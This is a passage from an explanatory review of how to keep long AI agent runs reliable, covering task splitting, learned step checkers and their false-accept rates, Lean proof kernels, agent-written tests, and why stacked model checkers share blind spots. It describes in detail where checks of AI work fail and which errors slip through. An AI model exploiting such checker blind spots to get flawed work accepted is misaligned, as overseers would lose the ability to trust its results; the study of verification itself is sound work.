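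Two studies, neither of which depended on voting, measured the effect of the other half of MAKER's design, splitting work into small pieces with fresh context. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, had a model reconcile a ledger one transaction at a time. They measured how its accuracy fell as the text grew, and how much accuracy was lost when one agent handed its work to another. From these measurements they predicted that a team of agents handling five transactions each would overtake a single agent at about ten transactions. The team did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rates were within nine percentage points of the predictions. In phone-control tasks, *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) found that removing the division of labour lowered performance by 26 percentage points on longer tasks and made no significant difference on short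 ones.

However, splitting a task into smaller pieces doesn't make the errors independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divides a tax decision into five subtasks, and a wrong classification can lead to wrong decisions about jurisdiction, rate and exemption. The quality of the split matters too. Anchan and Sen cite a study in which an expert-designed split raised GPT-5's score on one task from 57.0 to 96.5, while systems that devised their own splits failed at the task.

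## How well do learned checkers find the step that went wrong?

MAKER could count votes because every Hanoi move has one right answer in a fixed notation. Few steps in office work or programming do, so a gate on them usually has to be a language model that has learned to judge steps. Its value depends on its false-accept rate α and true-accept rate β. The earlier examples used assumed values for both.

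### Two ways to train a process reward model

A process reward model learns from worked solutions split into steps. In one method, people mark each step as right or wrong. The training data stops at the first mistake, because it is unclear whether a later step counts as right when the steps before it contain an error. Lightman and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which, according to Balcan and colleagues, showed that labels on each step give better results than labels on the final answer alone.

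The other method needs no human labels. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, cut solutions off at various points and had a model write ten continuations from each. The label for each partial solution is the share of its continuations that reach the known right answer.

These labels measure different things. A step that restates the problem is correct but may leave the model no closer to a solution. If the model usually corrects a wrong step later, most continuations from that step still succeed. The continuation label also depends on which model writes the continuations, and it is noisy with only ten. If a partial solution leads to the right answer 5% of the time, all ten continuations fail about 60% of the time, and the partial solution then gets the same label as a dead end.

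Both methods were developed on short mathematical solutions. Lee, Prasad and colleagues argue in *PRInTS* that the resulting models are poorly suited to long research tasks because they don't account for how an agent uses its tools and can't handle a rapidly growing record.

Training a separate checker seemed necessary because models were poor critics of their own work. In the GPT-4 experiment described earlier, from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023), the model ended with fewer right answers than it began with. Thinking models have since learned to fix some mistakes before they answer, but models are still poor critics of their own work in long runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that when nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their first mistake in only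 about one run in seven. Noticing the mistake hardly helped. In software work, agents solved the task 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed it. In terminal work, where the agent types commands into a Linux computer, the figures were 18% and 16%.

### Finding the first mistake in a long run

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs in software repair, terminal work and the analysis of biological data. Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A decision counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. The researchers then gave runs from this collection to six models and asked each to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. The table covers the failed runs.

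| Checker | Software: exact step | Software: within 3 steps | Terminal: exact step | Terminal: within 3 steps | Science: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 46% | 30% | 53% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 49% | 32% | 54% | 63% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19% | 32% | 23% | 40% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 31% | 28% | 47% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 31% | 32% | 54% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 17% | 25% | 42% | 39% |

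The science scores are weaker evidence than they look because they come from only 38 failed runs, which averaged about 12 steps. The annotators also saw a language model's suggestions while labelling the runs, which may have biased the labels towards mistakes that models find easily. In software and terminal work, errors in locating the mistake were largest on the longest runs.

Finding the step that went wrong is difficult partly because that step is not always well defined. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. When two annotators marked the same run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and steps more than 20 apart 38% of the time. Experts then settled the disagreements, and the best automatic method matched the final label in 24% of runs. In one run, a team of travel-planning agents treated a nightly room price as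 the price for two nights. Later checks corrected a separate sum in the budget but not the lodging total.

Judging the whole run avoids this ambiguity. Rahman and colleagues describe it as far easier than finding the step, citing F1 scores (which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of failures that get flagged) of up to 70% for software and 88% for terminal work. But three-quarters of the terminal runs in their benchmark had failed, so a checker that rejected every run would score 86%. The same checker would score 68% for software. The false-accept and true-accept rates, which can be calculated from their results, are more informative.

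| Checker | Software: α | Software: β | Software: β/α | Terminal: α | Terminal: β | Terminal: β/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 45% | 2.5 | 2% | 20% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 52% | 1.8 | 3% | 30% | 10.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 83% | 1.2 | 8% | 49% | 6.3 |

The gate in the earlier examples had a β/α of 9.5. Two of these checkers come close to that on terminal work, but only by rejecting at least 70% of the faultless runs. On software, acceptance is weak evidence that a run is right. Claude Opus 4.6 accepts 83% of the good runs but also 68% of the bad ones.

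### A small checker trained on real mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained a checker, Scout, from a model with only 4 billion parameters. Their labels showed which steps were wrong but not why, so they gave the labels to Gemini 3 Flash, had it write an explanation for every step, and kept only the explanations whose verdicts matched the labels. They first trained Scout to imitate these explanations, then had it write its own and used reinforcement learning to reward it for agreeing with the annotators.

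Because wrong steps are rare, the researchers based the reward on the share of right steps accepted multiplied by the share of wrong steps caught, which is β(1 − α) in the terms used here. A checker that accepts every step or rejects every step scores zero on this product. If the two shares were averaged instead, accepting every step would score 50%. The product made up 70% of the reward on failed runs, and the rest was for a correct verdict on the whole run.

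The Scout paper reports that Scout finds first mistakes better than the much larger models, even in science, which was not part of its training. The text gives no scores for this comparison, but it does give results for a related use, in which an agent attempts a task several times, Scout scores each complete run, and the system keeps the one with the best score. Success rose from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified (software repair), and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench (science).

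The terminal result is the most impressive, but the gain is seven or eight tasks out of 89. Most of Scout's training runs came from Terminal-Bench, so familiarity with its tasks may explain some of that gain. On SWE-bench, Scout beat Gemini 3 Flash in the same role by about three tasks out of 500. The science gain is small for a system with 16 attempts to choose from, although some transfer seems likely. None of these results shows how Scout would perform as a gate, where it would have to judge each step before seeing what came next.

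### Stronger generators make subtler errors

A checker's α depends on which model wrote the answers it checks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each of 15 models check answers from all 15. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text, all with known answers. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones. When the much stronger Qwen3-32B was the generator, it rejected only 17%, so its α rose from 32% to 83%.

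Harder problems don't explain the fall, because Zhou and colleagues compared error detection on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. The weak generators often contradicted themselves or made other easy-to-spot mistakes. Strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Nearly all the checkers showed the same fall, not just the one in the example above, which belongs to the same family as the generator and may share its misconceptions.

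Meanwhile, β stayed high and rose only slightly. By the odds rule for gates, moving to the stronger generator in this example helps only if it cuts the odds of an error by a factor of more than about 2.6. Otherwise, the increase in missed errors cancels the benefit. On one set of problems, the gap between 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5 after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

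A stronger checker didn't solve the problem. With strong generators, GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter checker both improved accuracy by at most about ten points. Hard problems also caused more false alarms, because checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. In 39% of the false alarms on the hard set, the checker's own solution contained a mistake. These experiments judged whole answers rather than steps, and they used models that are now old. Still, it makes sense to measure α again after replacing a generator.

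### 99% on research papers

The most striking recent improvement comes from economics. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces CRED, a benchmark that tests whether models can find errors in studies of public policy. It measures recall, the share of known errors that a checker reports (1 − α). The first reasoning models had a recall of around 30%. About eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models reached about 83%, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%.

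The 99% applies to a set of papers with a single error each. This suggests that researchers planted the errors, since it is easier to make papers with exactly one known error than to find them. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in *The Economist* that the same team ran an AI checker on 1,000 papers written by AI. The checker found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842.

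Planted errors may be easier to catch than those a generator makes itself. If someone changes one number in a finished paper, the text, table and conclusion may still reflect the old number. A generator that misreads its data at the start writes all three to fit the misreading. Zhou and colleagues observed this difference between weak and strong generators. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of 713 errors that language models inserted into scientific papers, lists among its challenges the need to avoid traces that would make the errors trivial to spot. Planted errors are also limited to the kinds that somebody thought to plant. CRED works from a list of error types, and its developers don't claim that the list is complete.

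Recall also fell when a paper contained more than one error, as nearly all the AI-written papers apparently do. A checker with high recall can still raise many false alarms. In a separate review that Cowen quotes, a research-checking firm used several AI models to check 100 papers accepted by leading economics journals. The review flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, although only one paper in ten had a grave error. A gate that stopped for every flagged issue would let almost nothing through, so a useful gate would have to tell grave errors from minor ones.

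Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that checkers' stated confidence was too unreliable to decide which papers could skip human review. Careful calibration can help. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Ni (2026) trained a small checker of agent runs that leaves uncertain cases to people. It could handle between 30% and 59% of the work, with a certified error rate below 10% on the cases it decided. A simpler method certified up to 98% of the work, but it treated the runs as independent when many were attempts at the same tasks, and its error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of resampled tests. Even the sound certificate allows far too many errors for a checker that decides whether a long chain can continue.

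### What a checker can learn from recorded runs

Because false accepts usually do more damage than false alarms, Balcan and colleagues count the two separately. False accepts are also harder to eliminate. In the earlier example with 1,024 candidate rules, allowing no false accepts raised the worst-case number of mistakes from 10 to 1,023. In earlier work, they found a similar gap when a checker learns from a fixed collection of examples. For ordinary accuracy, the number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of rules is, which is at most 10 for 1,024 rules. Ruling out false accepts can require a number of examples that grows with the number of rules.

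Balcan and colleagues also prove that finding the first wrong step in a chain and judging the latest step of an unfinished chain are equally hard to learn. Benchmarks that test mistake-finding are therefore relevant to gates, although a checker that reads a completed run has the advantage of seeing the steps that follow the mistake.

A checker's accuracy also depends on where its training examples come from. A checker trained on recordings of a generator working with an expert checker will sometimes reject a correct step that the expert would have accepted. The generator then takes a path that isn't in the recordings, and may make a kind of mistake that the checker has never seen. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which this raises the rate of false accepts by a factor proportional to the VC dimension, compared with a checker that gets expert feedback on the situations its own verdicts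 create.

The construction is a worst case, so it doesn't predict how much worse a real checker would perform. But Scout learned from recorded runs that no gate had interrupted, so it would face this shift if it were used as a gate. Balcan and colleagues show that recorded solutions can be enough for training if each problem has only a few correct solutions and the training data contains them all. Some textbook exercises might meet these conditions, but there are very many correct ways to write a program.

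The theory also assumes that anyone given the task and the previous steps can judge whether the next step is right. It doesn't require the step to be useful, so a chain could pass every check and never finish.

### Search with a generator and a checker that both err

Fadeeva and colleagues address that gap by using both kinds of training label. One score estimates whether the next step is correct, and the other estimates whether the solution can still succeed. Their system multiplies the two scores, raises the result to a chosen power, and accepts the step with that probability. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected steps, favouring those with better scores. It builds five solutions this way and chooses the final answer by vote.

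They compared this with beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions. The generator was a math model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the checkers had 7 billion.

| Method | Competition mathematics | Science questions | Average over five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unchecked answer | 70.6% | 56.0% | 47.9% |
| Vote among 25 unchecked answers | 76.5% | 63.4% | 56.2% |
| Beam search, step score only | 77.4% | 44.8% | 46.0% |
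| Random acceptance, both scores | 81.1% | 70.3% | 63.1% |

Beam search guided by the checker's step scores improved answers in mathematics, the subject the checker was trained on, but made science answers worse than using no checker. Outside the training material, widening the search lowered accuracy further. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate, and beam search always keeps the step with that score. Accepting each step with a probability proportional to its score is less vulnerable to any one bad score.

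These solutions average only 3 to 10 steps. Even in mathematics, the best method left about 19% of answers wrong, compared with 29% for one unchecked answer.

### What these accuracies would do for 1,000 steps

Rahman and colleagues' labels allow a rough estimate of the share of steps that are wrong in longer work. After a right step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software work and 5.3% in terminal work. After a wrong step, the next was wrong 40% and 58% of the time, so r in the earlier repair formula, x = e/(e + r), is 60% and 42%. The formula predicts that 4.8% and 11.2% of all steps are wrong. In the runs that supplied Scout's training data, 4.3% and 10.9% of steps were labeled wrong.

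An agent can return to correct steps without repairing the damage, since about 84% of failed runs ended on a step that looked right on its own. Final outcomes are a better guide to whether it recovered. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of software tasks and 19% of terminal tasks. Suppose that 28% of new errors in software and 81% in terminal work cause the task to fail, that these rates hold over 1,000 steps, and that every rejected step gets a fresh attempt.

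The estimate also needs a false-alarm rate. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 55% of faultless software runs, which averaged 36 steps. If its false alarms were independent across steps, that would mean a rate of 2.2% per step. The same calculation gives about 5% per step for terminal runs, and the table uses 5% throughout. The second row assumes that a gate would catch 27% of wrong steps in software work and 32% in terminal work, which are the best exact-step scores.

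| Wrong steps caught | Software: success over 1,000 steps | Terminal: success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (no checker) | 0.02% | about 0% |
| 27% or 32% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 91% | 62% |

The second row is probably too pessimistic, since a checker can miss the exact step and still stop the chain soon afterwards. Reaching the last row would require a checker to roughly match CRED's 99% on an agent's own mistakes, judged one step at a time. To give the agent an even chance of success, a checker would have to catch about 92% of wrong steps in software work and 98.5% in terminal work. The requirement is lower for software largely because a failing test or an error message often exposes a mistake that the agent missed.

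## What do proof checkers, tests and other outside checks add?

The learned checkers in the previous section missed more errors when a stronger generator made its mistakes look plausible. For some steps, a program can avoid this problem by running the code, recomputing the number or applying the rules of logic. The strictest of these checkers, the proof kernel, has a false-accept rate α close to zero, but that rate applies only to proofs of a statement that somebody has written down exactly.

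### How a kernel checks an inference

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. It treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, much as other languages treat 7 as an expression of the type "integer". A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When a proof applies this function to an argument, Lean's kernel checks that the argument has type A and rejects the proof if it doesn't. A short list of such rules covers every inference that Lean allows.

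The kernel would reject the faulty step in the earlier proof about even numbers. Rewriting 2k + 2j as 2(k + j + 1) requires an expression whose type is the statement that the two are equal, and no such expression exists because the statement is false. An agent's confident approval wouldn't change the result, because the kernel doesn't take confidence as an input.

Nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof, because the kernel checks every finished expression in the same way. A bad proof could pass only if the kernel had a bug, someone had added a false axiom, or the proof still contained "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Users guard against these problems by listing the axioms a theorem depends on and running a second, independently written kernel.

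The kernel also rejects correct arguments that leave out a detail. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, gives an example from a well-known proof about randomised algorithms. The proof needs n^k · 2^(−n) to be less than 1, which fails for some small n (if k is 2, for n = 2, 3 and 4), so Lean requires a separate argument for short inputs. The proof also uses the fact that a computer can combine some simple operations quickly. An earlier write-up on the blog didn't mention this because it is so obvious, but it is very complicated to formalise.

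A formal proof's "de Bruijn factor" is its length divided by the length of the human proof. Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that the factor is probably very large in this field. But AI is making these longer proofs easier to write. Before the post on Lean was published, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result that the draft had cited as lacking one.

### A proof of 13 million lines

The largest Lean proof so far is an AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles first presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to fix. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running its Claude model translated a later, simplified version of the argument into Lean over 11 days in August 2026, generating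 about six billion output tokens.

The result has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and 13 million lines. If each theorem had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong and nothing caught the errors, there would be only about a 5% chance that all the theorems were correct.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a companion document with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, shows how the checker worked during the run. The agents posted each theorem's statement to a shared platform, Prove2Me, as a node in a dependency graph. An agent could prove a theorem by assuming the statements it depended on, even if nobody had proved those yet. Lean accepted or rejected each proof separately, so a failed attempt at one step did not damage the rest.

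When the kernel rejects a proof, an agent learns only that the proof doesn't work, not that the statement is false. Other agents therefore usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it, to avoid wasting effort on false ones. These reviewers made mistakes. On the last day, one agent passed a false lemma because it had argued a case instead of computing it, and another agent computed the case and found a counterexample. The same evening, an agent discovered that it had approved a different lemma by cancelling a term on the wrong side of an equation.

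If nobody had caught those errors, they would have wasted time but not made the result wrong, because the kernel would have rejected any proof of a false lemma. An error-prone checker is well used this way, filtering out bad steps with little effort before an exact checker runs, because the exact checker keeps its false accepts out of the finished chain.

Checking every step exactly was not enough to establish the theorem. Prove2Me checked each proof separately, so it would have passed two theorems that each assumed the other. The team therefore recompiled everything and confirmed that the graph contained no circular dependencies. They also built the whole proof as a single project, which would have failed if any "sorry" remained or if the theorem used anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool replayed the proof through the kernel and confirmed that the theorem matched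 a reference statement. A second kernel, written in another language, also accepted the proof.

A kernel also does not keep a project organized. Anthropic's earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively, although Lean was checking their proofs then too. The successful attempt had the shared graph showing which theorems were still missing.

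This was a translation of known mathematics, but Lean can also help with the search for new results. Anthropic reports that Claude often formalises parts of a new argument while still working on it, apparently to test its hypotheses, much as it might run a numerical simulation.

### When the formal statement is not the intended one

People wrote one line of the Fermat project's Lean code, the statement of the theorem. A reader who wants to know what the 13 million lines prove needs to understand only that line and the definitions it uses, which are elementary. The names of the intermediate theorems are a less reliable guide to what has been proved. Those called "Ribet" and "Mazur" are restricted versions of famous theorems that cover only what the proof needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general results.

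Statements about computation are harder to read. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts, and the hypothesis was that no algorithm could avoid exponential growth. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it with machine-checked proofs. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

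To state this result in Lean, someone has to define a formula, an algorithm, a computer and its running time, and a mistake in any definition changes the theorem. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". AI models made that comparison. Both companies' Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, while their papers used a model of an ordinary computer. An independent researcher, Carlos Toledo, later reported machine checks linking the two. But Toledo says that whether the Lean definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem".

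OpenAI's Lean theorem has a slightly weaker time bound than the theorem in its paper, with an extra factor of log log n in the exponent (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Either bound refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. The kernel could not have detected the mismatch, because it checks only the Lean proof and does not compare the theorem with the paper.

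Szeider also calculated how large an input must be before the algorithm does better than trying every setting. The version with the paper's best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Every line of the proof is correct, and the theorem settles the question about growth that interested complexity theorists, but it doesn't provide a faster program for scheduling or chip design.

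A kernel therefore keeps the risk of error from growing with the length of the proof, but it can't remove the risk that the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. If that risk is 1%, the project has about a 1% chance of having proved the wrong thing, whether the proof has 100 lines or 13 million.

### Tests that are incomplete or wrong

Most software has no proof of correctness, so developers test it by running it on example inputs and comparing the output with an expected result. A test shows what the program does with that input, but not whether the expected result is right or what the program does with other inputs.

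Coding agents often write both the program and its tests. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, point out that an agent that misreads the specification will build the same misreading into both, so the tests pass despite the mistake. In the bank example, an agent that overlooks the words "in thousands" might write a test that expects revenue of $4,200 when the company earned $4.2 million, and its code would pass because it contains the same error.

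Their experiment did not produce this failure. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services, such as one that handles documents and payments, five times each. All 15 programs were correct, perhaps because the model was strong and the specifications were precise. To measure how well the tests detected faults, the researchers planted 46 faults in reference versions of the services and counted how many each set of tests caught.

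| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught | Correct programs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85% | 0 of 15 |
| Same model, new context, specification only | 94% | 6 of 15 |
| Same model, new context, specification and code | 95% | 6 of 15 |
| Same model, new context, specification first and then code | 96% | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5, specification first and then code | 87% | 0 of 15 |

The builder's tests had an α of about 15% on these faults because they left some behaviour untested. For example, the payment service used a key to recognise repeated requests, so that a retry would not charge the customer twice. The builder correctly tied each key to the user but never tested this, so a planted fault that tied the key to the login session passed the builder's tests in every run. The same model caught more faults when it started without the builder's conversation or tests.

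The last column of the table shows false alarms. The builder's tests blocked nothing because the builder had revised its program and tests until they agreed. Of the tests that blocked the most correct programs, only about 0.7% wrongly failed the reference program. But a program has to pass every test, so false alarms compound just as errors do in a chain. If each of 100 tests had an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, about half of all correct programs would fail at least one. Most of the wrong tests demanded behaviour that the specification left open.

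The software that ran the tests was a bigger source of false alarms. It called every test without arguments, so tests that needed them crashed and counted as failures. These crashes accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that seemed invalid, and the most thorough set of tests initially blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs. The table uses scores recalculated with those tests working. One builder correctly diagnosed the crashes and left its program unchanged. None of the false alarms led a builder to break a correct program, so the breakage rate b in the repair formula was zero in this small sample.

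Tests can also help expose an unclear specification. When the verifier worked from the specification before seeing any code, it produced at least one open question in 91% of runs. The questions included whether an empty payment key was valid, but never whether an administrator may read every user's documents, which the specification also left unsettled. A person still has to decide what the specification should require, and real use may show that its assumptions about the world were wrong.

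Success tests for an agent's actions have the same limits, which is how duplicate payments got past them in the AppWorld experiments.

### Exact recalculation with a fallible comparison

An outside check can combine an exact step with a fallible one. In the spreadsheet system that Dastidar evaluated, Claude Opus 4.6 edits a workbook through software that writes formulas without computing them, so Claude can't see their results. A separate program, LibreOffice, then recalculates every formula. A small trained model compares the new values with what the task asked for, and if it flags a discrepancy, Claude tries to fix it.

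As reported earlier, this loop flagged 8 of 40 wrong results and repaired 6. The repaired results had defects that recalculation makes visible, mainly formulas that gave unexpected values. Recalculation can show that a cell contains 4,200, but the small model has to judge whether that value is correct. A formula that adds up the wrong column still recalculates without an error. Dastidar has not yet sorted the 32 missed errors by cause, but expects that exact rules in place of the small model would have caught many of them.

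The loop added only 1.5 percentage points to the system's accuracy. The model alone scored 80.25% on a public leaderboard, better prompts and tools raised the score to 89.75%, and the loop raised it to 91.25%. The 9.5-point gain from prompts and tools is approximate because the leaderboard run used a different setup, and the company was testing its own product. Still, the checks seem to have contributed much less than the rest of the system.

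When Claude compared the recalculated values itself, it rescued two tasks, while the small model rescued six. That was a single run, and it can't show whether the small model did better because of its training or because it had not written the workbook.

### Which steps admit an outside check

A step can have an outside check if someone can specify what a correct answer is before seeing the result, and a machine can then compare the result with that standard. Many steps only partly meet this condition.

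| Step | Outside check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Draw an inference in a formal proof | Run the kernel | Whether the theorem is the intended one |
| Add up a column | Recalculate the sum | Whether it is the right column |
| Convert euros to dollars | Recompute with a published rate | Whether to use the average or the year-end rate |
| Write a function | Run tests | Untested inputs and wrong expected results |
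| Record a payment | Read it back from the database | Whether the customer wanted it |
| Summarise the year fairly | None | Almost everything |

For steps like the last one, developers have to rely on judgement. Dastidar's company also built a check for questions that rest on invented facts or methods, where no program can look up the answer. It splits a question into separate claims, and a small model accepts or rejects each one. With Claude Opus 4.6, the system correctly rejected 97 of 100 such questions, compared with 87 for the model alone. It also engaged with all 100 legitimate questions in a separate set. However, models also graded the rejections, so both the check and its measured accuracy depend on models' judgement.

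Exact outside checks effectively shorten a chain. Suppose 900 of 1,000 steps have an exact outside check and the system retries them until they pass, while the other 100 have no check and a 1% error rate. The chain then succeeds 37% of the time, like an unchecked chain of 100 steps. If only 10 steps lack a check, it succeeds 90% of the time. But the steps without a check are often the ones that require interpretation, so their error rate may well be higher than average. At a 3% error rate, the chain with 100 unchecked steps would succeed only about 5% of the time.

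## What happens to the guarantees when the checker shares the generator's mistakes?

The earlier calculations for several gates assumed that the gates err independently, but checkers that are themselves models may all miss what the generator missed. Software engineers once made the same assumption about "N-version programming", in which several teams write the same program without communicating and the system compares the outputs. They hoped that teams working separately would make independent mistakes.

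Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work isn't enough. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

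where E is the average and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Independence predicts the first term alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so programs written in complete isolation still tend to fail together.

Their illustration uses two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. The excess grows as difficulty varies more. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) works through a case with five inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Two randomly chosen programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as independence predicts.

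Eckhardt and Lee also calculated that, with one assumed spread of difficulty, majority voting would need 17 versions to get the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the versions failed independently. In another example, at least half of all possible programs failed on each of a few inputs, so no number of versions could bring the failure rate below five in a million.

A wrong step gets through a stack of checkers only if every checker accepts it, so the same mathematics applies. Errors take the place of inputs, and the chance that a checker accepts a given error takes the place of an input's difficulty.

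### Late gates face the errors that fool the checker

The odds law from Aksu gives every error the same false-accept rate α. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, lets α vary from one error to another. A checker might catch a misplaced decimal point almost every time and a plausible misreading almost never. For any one error, the gates' verdicts are still independent, so that error passes k gates with probability α^k. Averaged over the generator's errors,

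P(a wrong answer survives k gates) = E[α^k]

This is Eckhardt and Lee's formula with k in place of two. It always gives at least as many survivors as the independent formula, (E[α])^k. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) derives the same inequality for committees that must approve unanimously.

Extra errors survive because each gate removes mostly the errors that are easy to catch, leaving a larger share of hard ones for the next gate. Han calls this a survivorship effect. Suppose there are 1,000 errors, and the checker accepts 750 easy ones 10% of the time and 250 hard ones 90% of the time, so α averages 30%. The first gate passes about 75 easy errors and 225 hard ones. Three-quarters of the errors reaching the second gate are now hard, so that gate passes 70% of the errors it receives. The third gate passes 87% of those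 that reach it, leaving about 183 errors. If the gates were independent, each would pass 30%, leaving 27. The same kind of selection can make an agent's overall hazard rate fall when tasks differ in difficulty.

Han measures the spread of α by the correlation between two verdicts on the same error:

ρ = Var(α) / (ᾱ(1 − ᾱ))

where ᾱ is the average of α. The correlation is 0 if every error has the same α, and 1 if each error passes either always or never. A checker that gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same text has a correlation of 1, so running it twice achieves nothing. Li and Hai found that resampling one language model often comes close to this.

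In Han's main example, the generator is right half the time and the checker never rejects a right answer. The average α and the correlation are both 0.3, and α varies between 0 and 1 following a beta distribution. The last column follows from Han's formulas.

| Gates | Reliability if gates were independent | Actual reliability | Share of arriving errors that the last gate accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
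| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

The first gate performs exactly as the independence assumption predicts, so a developer who tests one gate and extrapolates will see nothing wrong. After five gates the failure rate is 20 times the predicted rate, and after ten it is about 3,000 times the predicted rate.

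Under independence, reliability improves exponentially, because each gate removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. Here the improvement is only polynomial. For large k, the share of surviving errors falls in proportion to

1/k^b

where b is larger when errors with an α close to 1 are rarer. In Han's example b is about 1.63. Cutting the surviving errors tenfold takes about two more gates if they are independent, but about four times as many gates if they are correlated like this.

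### The blind-spot limit on a chain

With polynomial improvement, the share of errors that pass every check still approaches zero as k grows. A *blind spot*, a class of errors that the checker accepts every time, prevents this. If a share s of the generator's errors lies in the blind spot, E[α^k] can never fall below s, however large k is.

In a chain where every error is fatal, each attempt at a step is a blind-spot error with probability εs, and such an error passes every gate. Even if the gates catch everything else and never reject a right step, the chain's chance of success can't exceed about

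(1 − εs)^n ≈ exp(−nεs)

This is the formula for a chain in which some errors are never repaired, with the blind-spot share as the unrepaired fraction.

Suppose the generator errs on 1% of steps, the chain has 1,000 steps and 5% of errors lie in the blind spot. Then the chain contains an average of 0.5 blind-spot errors (nεs), and success stays at about 60% however many gates the developer adds. The table compares this checker with two others. All three miss an average of 10% of errors (α) and raise no false alarms. In both correlated cases, the correlation ρ is 0.47.

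| Gates per step | Independent gates | Correlated gates, no blind spot | Correlated gates, 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 90% | 59% | 59% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 70% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 89% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 98.9% | 60% |

Three independent gates at each step would give 99%. Correlated gates without a blind spot can also reach 99%, but it takes 112 at each step. At a milder correlation of 0.3, with α again following a beta distribution, it would take 15.

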